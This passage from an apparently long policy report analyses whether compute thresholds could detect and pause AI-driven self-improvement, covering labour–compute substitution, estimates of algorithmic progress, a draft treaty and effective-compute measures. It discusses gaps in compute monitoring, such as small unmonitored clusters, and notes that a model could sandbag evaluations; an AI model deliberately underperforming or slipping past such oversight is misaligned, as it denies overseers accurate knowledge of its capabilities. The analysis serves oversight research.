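F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits research effort. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

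Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, so γ is 0.5, and both start at 1. AI then increases labour tenfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, every exponent in the formula is −1, and research effort rises to

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

If σ is 1, it rises to √10, or about 3.2. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5√10)², or about 4.3. The gap widens as AI adds more labour:

| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | Research effort at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
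|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

As a company adds AI researchers, research effort keeps rising at σ = 2 but can never exceed twice its starting level at σ = 0.5. An inspector who measured experiment compute perfectly would get the same reading in all nine cases.

Algorithmic progress speeds up by less than research effort does. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate of progress depends on F^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses 0.6 for λ in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). With that value, the three results for a tenfold increase in labour fall to 1.4, 2.0 and 2.4.

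A company can add AI labour without adding chips. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Hardware can also improve in ways that a count of operations doesn't measure. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its recent findings, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's measure of the capacity to run agents includes memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second.

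### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When the price of compute falls relative to wages, a company should buy more compute per employee, and σ measures how large that response is. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job sites, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used.

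The model has two versions, which measure compute differently. The first uses the total number of operations available for research. Fitting it gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by the training compute of those models. This version gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

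The two versions give different results because the price of an operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If the price per operation halves while the largest models come to need ten times as many operations, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute throughout the period. The first version uses the price per operation, which fell, so the increased spending would make sense if compute could replace labour. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose, so the increased spending would make sense if companies could not do without compute.

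Whitfill and Wu see an advantage in each version. The first has better data. But if total operations were the right input, the size of the largest models should have made no difference to the estimate, and it made a very large difference. This is weak evidence for complements, since both versions could be wrong.

Their data on research compute are particularly weak. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, with the other 90% going to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. The two sources may define research differently. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, σ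 would not change. If the true ratio drifted over the decade, σ would change, and the second version is especially vulnerable to this.

Both versions also rely on how companies combined chips with human researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. AI systems doing research might be better than people at predicting the result of a large experiment from a small one. If so, they could run many more useful experiments on the same chips, and compute would limit research less than before, even if the second version describes the past correctly.

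Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute, which suggests that compute matters but does not strictly set the pace. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the data behind this debate are weaker than most people realise and that experiments would be the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

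### When progress speeds itself up

So far the increase in labour has been a single event. In a self-improvement loop, each improvement adds more labour, which produces further improvements. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research labour ever spent on it doubles. In Forethought's model, software has doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or gains something equally useful.

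Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, so does the available research labour. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last one, and twice the labour delivers it in the same time. If r is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much research and arrives sooner, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the research needed grows faster than the AI workforce because ideas become harder to find, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

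Forethought writes this as

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p is the number of times the pace of progress would double if the amount of labour suddenly doubled. Its central estimate of p is 0.3. It assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, and its central guess is that full automation of AI research would at first make this eight times faster, or about every 11 days. With r at its central estimate of 1.2, each later doubling would take about 3% less time than the one before. With r at 0.6, each would take about 15% more.

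Even in the slower case, progress would stay unusually fast for about a year and a half if r remained at 0.6. Software would double 15 times before its doubling time returned to three months, compared with six doublings in the same period at the old pace. AI-driven research can therefore speed up progress markedly, which is the onset of recursive self-improvement as defined earlier, without ever becoming self-sustaining. A pause triggered only by proof that r was above 1 could miss such a surge entirely.

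The central estimate of r, 1.2, involves a good deal of judgement. Forethought started from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. It raised this to about 4 to include gains in capability and post-training. Then, assuming that compute is fixed, it lowered r to 3 because compute for experiments would not grow, and to 1.7 because there would be no new, larger hardware on which to find easy improvements. Finally, it lowered r to 1.2 to account for diminishing returns as software improves. The full range is 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump at about 60%.

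Forethought assumes that σ is 1. Its central values include 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for the weight of labour and 0.25 for the rate at which improvements get harder to find, so r is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2. Whitfill and Wu's analysis shows how r changes with σ. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually do without additional compute, so labour's weight drops out of the formula and r becomes 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing and r falls towards zero, so the loop could continue only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off runaway progress.

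Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through data that companies could publish. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour or compute. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

(growth in algorithmic efficiency / growth in research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

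They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the first factor, the return on research effort, is about 1. The third factor is about 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and Epoch AI's index and assuming that better algorithms and more compute raise capability equally well. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the loop to sustain itself. This means that each one-point gain on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. With compute fixed, the next point takes roughly 15% better algorithms, and at past rates of return that takes roughly 15% more research effort.

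One estimate of how close the world is to this condition uses the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineering productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded, if spread evenly over the 16 points. Meeting the condition over the whole period would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

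The comparison probably overstates how much AI has helped, since the fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and covers only the human part of research. But each point may have added more recently than the average suggests. If the first eight points had each added 3% and the last eight 15% each, the total would still have been close to fourfold, and the condition would already be roughly met. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point has been rising.

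The threshold of 15% is also uncertain. One estimate they list puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other change, the requirement falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% they observed. So whether the observed figure meets the requirement depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress is used.

An acceleration could also start and then stall, because Amdahl's law applies to algorithms too. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten, training becomes 1.8 times more efficient, and further work on that process can add little. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI helps most where results are easy to check, and some of those areas have little room for improvement. For example, code that already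 uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

### What this means for a compute trigger

If compute is the bottleneck, the total compute a company devotes to research helps indicate how fast its research can go. In the example with σ at 0.5, labour alone could at most double research effort. Any further increase would need more chips for experiments, so a limit on research compute would slow progress. But current laws are based on the compute used to train one model, and Epoch AI estimates that final training runs were only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a trigger would also have to cover the other nine-tenths.

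A compute threshold would also have to allow for ordinary growth. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. Research compute could therefore grow quickly at a company whose AI systems did little research. A rise in total research compute would show that faster progress was possible, but not that AI was the cause.

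If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the speed of research depends on the ratio of research compute to the size of the largest models. A company that increased both tenfold could run no more such experiments than before. If it kept its largest models the same size and put all its new chips into research, it could run many more, but a threshold on training runs would not register the change.

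One version of the bottleneck suits a training-compute trigger better. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have tended to help mainly at larger scales. If this continues, AI researchers might discover algorithms that add little until their developer trains a larger model, and sustained acceleration would require larger and larger runs. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their companies kept building larger ones. If compute were fixed, AI systems might look for algorithms that don't need larger models.

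If labour can substitute for compute, an acceleration can start with no visible change in compute. A company could improve its algorithms and run more AI researchers on the same chips, or move chips from serving customers to research. Its purchases and electricity use might look the same in the months just before and after the acceleration. A trigger set on total compute would then go off early or late depending on how fast the company was growing.

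The disagreement over σ matters less at the start of an acceleration than later. Even at σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by about 80% before a shortage of compute holds it back, and many people would call that markedly faster. Compute triggers could therefore miss the early part of an acceleration whichever view of σ is right, but they have a better chance of detecting the later part if compute is the bottleneck.

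## How better algorithms lower the compute a given capability needs

Training compute becomes a worse guide to capability over time, even if the count is perfectly verified. Suppose that when a threshold took effect, training a model that could do useful AI research took exactly that much compute. A year later, developers would have better model designs, training methods and data, and could train an equally capable model with less compute. The threshold would be too high, and the error would grow every year.

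Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers usually express its growth as the factor, g, by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If g is 3, a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train last year takes 3 × 10^25 this year. Recent estimates of g differ so much that a compute threshold could stay useful for years or for only a few months.

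### Estimating the rate

The simplest method is to pick a capability level, such as a benchmark score, and plot the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. The slope of the line through those models gives g. A second method is to fit a statistical formula that relates capability to compute and release date, using data from many models. Researchers can then use the formula to work out how much better a later model is than an earlier one trained with the same compute.

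The most widely quoted figure, about 3× a year, comes from a statistical model that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They used data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this alongside two other figures of 3× to 4× a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the added figures is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other is based on the falling price of running models, not the compute used to train them.

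Later studies have mostly produced higher estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about 6× a year with a statistical model and 10× with trend lines, though they considered the second method unreliable. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, drew trend lines through models from 2023 to 2025 at twelve capability levels. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels was about 60×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) still estimated 3× a year.

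*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Ho (2026), collects these estimates and adds a best guess of 10× a year.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
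| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cross-check | Lines on a graph | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher | Lines on a graph, then judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | Judgement, covering all training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals and one is the spread of the results. But they overlap a great deal, and all of them include both 3× and 40×.

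### Why the estimates disagree

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3× to 60× a year. The low estimate, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, covers only pre-training and uses data up to 2023. The high estimate, from Scher, uses data from later years, when post-training was improving quickly. The two estimates measure different things, but part of the difference may be because algorithmic progress sped up.

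Scher also measures how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it, which the post calls catch-up progress. Frontier progress, by contrast, is how much better the best models would become through new methods alone. Catch-up may be faster, because followers know that the capability is achievable and can train on text written by the leader's model. Frontier progress matters more for predicting when a capability will first appear, and catch-up progress for predicting when smaller developers will have it.

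There are also only twelve slopes in Scher's data, and they range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, which is why the median and the average are so far apart. Comparing two models released close together can give absurd rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, probably just because Grok 4 was inefficient. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

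A more careful comparison in Scher's post is between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier, and used about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40× a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it takes more compute to run, which offsets some of the savings from training.

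Statistical models avoid these jumps but depend on assumptions. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Because companies' methods differ, Ho now accepts that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated. For its main estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* infers how capability rises with compute from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, so any method that uses benchmark scores may overstate progress.

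### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the alternative with an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. The improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 10× in total, and they estimated that others described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10. The combined reduction is less than 100×, whereas Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

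In one comparison, the LSTM, the older type of language model that the transformer replaced, needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to about 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, brought the total efficiency gain to 3,360×. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

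On this account, much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas came from a few old ideas that helped more as companies built larger models. If so, pausing large training runs would also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated by roughly five orders of magnitude. They did not test post-training, and they left better data out of their total because the evidence on it was so uncertain. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the progress. One reason is that models kept improving in the year before Ho's essay without much growth in training compute.

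In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) also found large reductions in the compute that smaller models need. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. This figure includes gains from data, fine-tuning and distillation, which Gundlach and colleagues mostly left out. That makes it more relevant to a threshold, because a capable model is equally worrying whether its developer improved the algorithm or the data.

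### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

If a capability needs C0 FLOP today and the requirement falls g-fold each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t.

Suppose training a model that could substantially speed up AI research would take 10^26 FLOP with current methods. Nobody knows the real figure, but this one matches the American threshold.

| g | Compute needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
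|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

With g at 3, the requirement falls to about the EU's threshold of 10^25 in two years. With g at 60, it is well below that threshold after one year. The requirement falls tenfold in about 25 months in the first case and in less than seven in the second. The last figure in the table is hard to believe, since it would mean that a training run smaller than many university projects could produce a frontier capability, but it follows from assuming that a rate of 60× lasts for three years.

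The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which is least likely during recursive self-improvement. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic research, developers make a year's progress in six months. The requirement then falls threefold twice in a year, and g rises from 3 to 9. If AI triples the pace, g becomes 27. In general, when AI speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of a, the formula becomes

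C(t) = C0 / g^(at).

Because a is in the exponent, a modest acceleration has a large effect. After one year, the 10^26 requirement would be 3.3 × 10^25 at the old pace, 1.1 × 10^25 at double the pace and 3.7 × 10^24 at triple. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date fastest during the event it is supposed to detect. Ho doubts that automating AI research would produce five orders of magnitude of progress in a year, but gives it about a 15% chance. Such progress would lower the requirement from 10^26 to 10^21.

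Fast efficiency progress also makes self-improvement more likely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration. In this model, AI systems have to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also do more research per unit of compute. Fast improvement in only one of these is not enough, because AI that can do more tasks without being more efficient has to divide the same compute among them, while AI that is more efficient but can't do more tasks is still limited by how fast people do the rest.

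Tadepalli ran many simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges, and the acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of them. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other quantities combined. A self-sustaining acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress was slowest, but occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. So if this model is roughly right, a fixed threshold is most likely to fail when a pause trigger would be most needed.

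Ho argues that the older estimate of 3× algorithmic progress a year understates how much progress each unit of research effort has produced, which would make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely. But if much of that progress came from larger training runs, AI researchers working with fixed compute would achieve less than the past suggests. After looking into the question, Ho considers such an acceleration less likely than before, though still possible.

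### Why the largest runs still matter

Better algorithms also let the largest training runs produce more capable models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets every developer get more capability from the same budget. The developer that spends the most on compute benefits from the performance effect, so it normally reaches a new capability first, and others follow as the cost falls.

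Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to training compute. In their data, compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. The first model able to accelerate AI research may therefore come from one of the largest training runs, even if much smaller runs could match it a year or two later, and one run is enough to trigger a pause.

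The first model able to accelerate research could come from a training run below the threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would probably have been crossed already. Suppose regulators instead set the threshold at 10^28 FLOP because they believe a model able to accelerate research would need that much compute with current methods. If the largest runs start at 10^26 FLOP and keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach the threshold in about 2.9 years.

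Meanwhile, the compute needed falls. With g at 3, the largest runs and the falling requirement meet when

(5 × 3)^t = 100,

which is after about 1.7 years, at roughly 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The capability does first appear in the largest run, as the argument predicts, but the trigger is still more than six times too high and will not go off for another 14 months. With g at 10, the delay is about 20 months. To avoid it, regulators would have to set the trigger low enough to allow for future progress, which makes a false alarm more likely, or lower it as methods improve.

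### Lowering the threshold

Regulators could try to keep up by dividing the threshold by g every year. But they would have to choose g in advance, and the error from a wrong choice would compound each year. If they lowered the threshold threefold a year while the compute requirement fell tenfold a year, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years. If they lowered it 60-fold while the requirement fell only threefold, it would be 20 times too low after one year, and a model that posed no special danger could trigger a pause.

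A schedule also fails if AI speeds up the research. Estimates of g come from models that developers have already released, so they describe past progress. If regulators planned for 3× a year and AI then doubled the pace, the threshold would be three times too high after one year and nine times too high after two. Regulators could review the rate more often, but they would have to detect the acceleration by other means before they could correct the threshold that was meant to reveal it.

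Most of the pressure on existing thresholds is to raise them. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act has no formula for adjusting its threshold automatically, and cites a recommendation to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to identify the most advanced models, because developers train those with more and more compute. But a threshold that represents a fixed capability has to fall as the compute needed for that capability falls. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold, the ratio between the two thresholds grows 15-fold a year. A pause therefore could not simply use the threshold from a law that selects models for scrutiny. Another option is to restate the threshold in effective compute.

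### Restricting algorithmic research

The other remedy is to slow the improvement in algorithms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that limits both compute and research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. Barnett helped write the treaty, so the estimate of 60×, the range that includes it and the draft treaty all come from the same small team.

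The treaty would set three thresholds:

- Countries would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- They would prohibit further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the treaty.
- Runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits would need advance approval and monitoring.

These caps would apply from the start, without waiting for signs of self-improvement. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They put the main limit slightly below the compute used for strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. If g is 3, algorithmic progress closes a gap of that size in one year.

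The treaty has no fixed schedule for lowering the thresholds. The head of its technical body could change them immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. The technical body would also test models from the monitored runs, which would help it notice if the same amount of compute had started to produce more capability.

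The research limits would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Officials would either ban each kind of restricted work or allow it under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Any training run large enough to need approval could use only techniques on an official list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had broken the research rules.

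Scher and colleagues recognise that banning research is usually a bad idea, but they argue that limiting compute alone would leave algorithmic progress untouched. Even if algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large as the year before. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which is about two years' progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning.

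Verifying such a ban would be much harder than counting chips. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, auditors placed inside some organisations, and interviews with researchers. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but small groups using unusual methods on ordinary computers could escape notice. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the research. The ban would therefore have to be in place before the acceleration that would trigger a pause.

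### When small clusters are enough

Compute limits also depend on inspectors finding the computers. The draft treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore reach the prohibited level, but only very slowly.

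As algorithms improve, the same cluster can achieve more. A cluster that can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year has 1/200 of the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run in that time. If a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the cluster will be able to reach it with a year of compute in about 4.8 years if g is 3, 2.3 years if g is 10, and 16 months if g is 60. If AI doubles the pace of progress from g = 3, which raises g to 9, the 4.8 years become 2.4.

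Governments could respond by lowering the size limit, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small clusters, each within the limit. Barnett concludes that if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

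Scale dependence might delay this, since small runs gain less from better algorithms. But a year-long run on 16 H100s would use several times the roughly 10^23 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of 3,360×. Their estimate of less than 100× came from far smaller experiments, so it is weak evidence that the gain would be small on a cluster of this size.

Small clusters may matter even sooner for running models than for training them. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. Once a model that can do AI research exists, its owner could use it to improve algorithms without another large training run. Other countries could not verify that every copy had been deleted, so inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters for signs of it running. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such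 a model.

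## Effective compute and proposals to index thresholds to it

Effective compute is a way of counting training compute that gives credit for better methods. In its simplest form it is

E = A × C,

where C is physical training compute in FLOP and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen reference date. On that date A equals 1. If methods later become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 reference-date FLOP, because a developer with the old methods would have needed three times as many operations to train an equally capable model.

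If the physical compute in the largest runs grows 4× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12× a year, or 144× in two years. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for ln 4 / ln 12, or about 56%, of that growth, and a rule that counts only operations misses the 44% that comes from efficiency.

In principle, a threshold in effective compute would not go out of date, because the matching limit on physical compute is the threshold divided by algorithmic efficiency (A), so it falls as fast as A grows. This would work even if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, making A grow 9× a year instead of 3×. But someone has to measure A, which can't be read from a meter or a purchase record.

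### Three ways to estimate the efficiency gain

Effective compute is a relative measure. Heim and Koessler point out that it has a value only once someone has chosen a reference model and a measure of performance. An analyst draws a reference curve showing how performance rose with compute under the old methods, then finds the point where the curve matches the new model's performance. Dividing the compute at that point by the compute the new model used gives A.

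One measure of performance is loss on text the model has not seen. With fixed methods, the part of the loss that training can remove falls by a roughly constant proportion for every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and it has the form

removable loss = k × C^(−b),

where k and b are constants that the analyst fits to a series of training runs. If the new model's removable loss is a fraction f of what the old methods would have given with the same compute, then

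A = (1/f)^(1/b).

If a model's removable loss is 10% lower than expected, f is 0.9, and A is about 2.9 if b is 0.1 or about 8.2 if b is 0.05. These values are only illustrative, but a small change in the slope of the curve changes A a lot. The analyst also needs the loss of every model on the same text and the compute of every run. Developers have these figures but rarely publish them for their best models.

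A second approach compares benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this purpose because it estimates how hard each test is at the same time as how capable each model is. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 6.5 points for each unit of ln C, if a model scores d points more than the reference curve predicts for its compute, then

A = e^(d/6.5).

A model 10 points above the curve has an A of about 4.7. If the score is off by three points in either direction, A could be anywhere from 2.9 to 7.4. By the same formula, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 correspond to roughly a 12-fold increase in effective compute, regardless of how much came from more chips and how much from better methods.

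Outsiders with access to a released model can run the tests themselves, though they usually have to estimate its training compute. They can't test models that a company uses only internally unless the company gives them access. Scores are easier to manipulate than loss. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could pick favourable tests or train a model to underperform on them, and that a model could underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores also depend on how a model is prompted, including whether it may reason step by step before answering.

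The third approach is ablation. A developer trains two versions of a small model, one with a new technique and one without, and measures how much less compute the first needs to reach the same performance. Multiplying the savings from all the new techniques gives an estimate of A. Ablation is the only one of these approaches that traces the gain to particular techniques, so a developer that also recorded who invented each one could estimate how much of the gain came from AI. Outsiders can't use this approach because it requires a full list of the company's techniques, many of them trade secrets, and a pair of training runs for each.

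Savings from separate techniques don't always multiply. Three techniques that each cut compute by a factor of 1.5 would together cut it by a factor of 3.4 if they were independent, but only by about 2.3 if two of them removed the same waste. Savings can also change with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, so the developer has to extrapolate from small runs to large ones.

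All three approaches work better when a new method reduces the compute needed for an existing ability than when it adds a new ability.

| Approach | Data needed | Who holds the data | What can happen when a method brings a new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching loss | Loss on the same text, and compute, for old and new models | The developer | Loss hardly changes, so A stays near 1 |
| Matching benchmark scores | Scores on shared tests, and training compute | Outsiders can collect scores for released models; the developer holds exact compute figures and internal models | The old methods never reach the score, so A has no finite value |
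| Ablation | A pair of training runs for each technique | The developer | The small test models lack the ability either way, so the technique seems to add nothing |

Reasoning training seems to have made OpenAI's o1 far better at mathematics than GPT-4o for little extra compute, but its loss on ordinary text might not have improved at all. To measure the gain in effective compute from benchmark scores instead, an analyst would have to estimate how much larger GPT-4o would have needed to be to match o1 without reasoning training. It might have needed to be 100 or 10,000 times larger, or no size might have been enough. The skills that matter most for AI research, such as planning an experiment and working on it for days, may also come from training that takes little extra compute and whose effect is hard to express as effective compute.

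Heim and Koessler describe the choice of measure as a trade-off. Loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly, but it reveals little about practical effects. Benchmarks are closer to practical use, but their scores can jump suddenly. Heim and Koessler add that, despite its name, effective compute based on loss is no better a guide to risk than plain training compute.

### Effective compute in company safety policies

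AI companies have used effective compute mainly to decide when to test a model. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It suggested tracking effective compute by how capabilities scaled, for instance through loss on a test set.

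Anthropic paired the 4× interval with a 6× safety buffer, meaning that a model should fail the tests well before it became dangerous. Suppose models start to fail the tests at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. A model tested at 99 units passes. Its next test comes at 396 units, where it fails but is not yet dangerous. Because the interval was smaller than the buffer, a model could not in theory cross both levels between two tests. Anthropic used effective compute only to schedule the tests. If a model failed one, Anthropic would pause training unless it already had the necessary protections in place.

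OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the company's promise to evaluate all its frontier models, including at every twofold increase in effective compute during training. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, with early-warning tests to cover the gaps between these evaluations.

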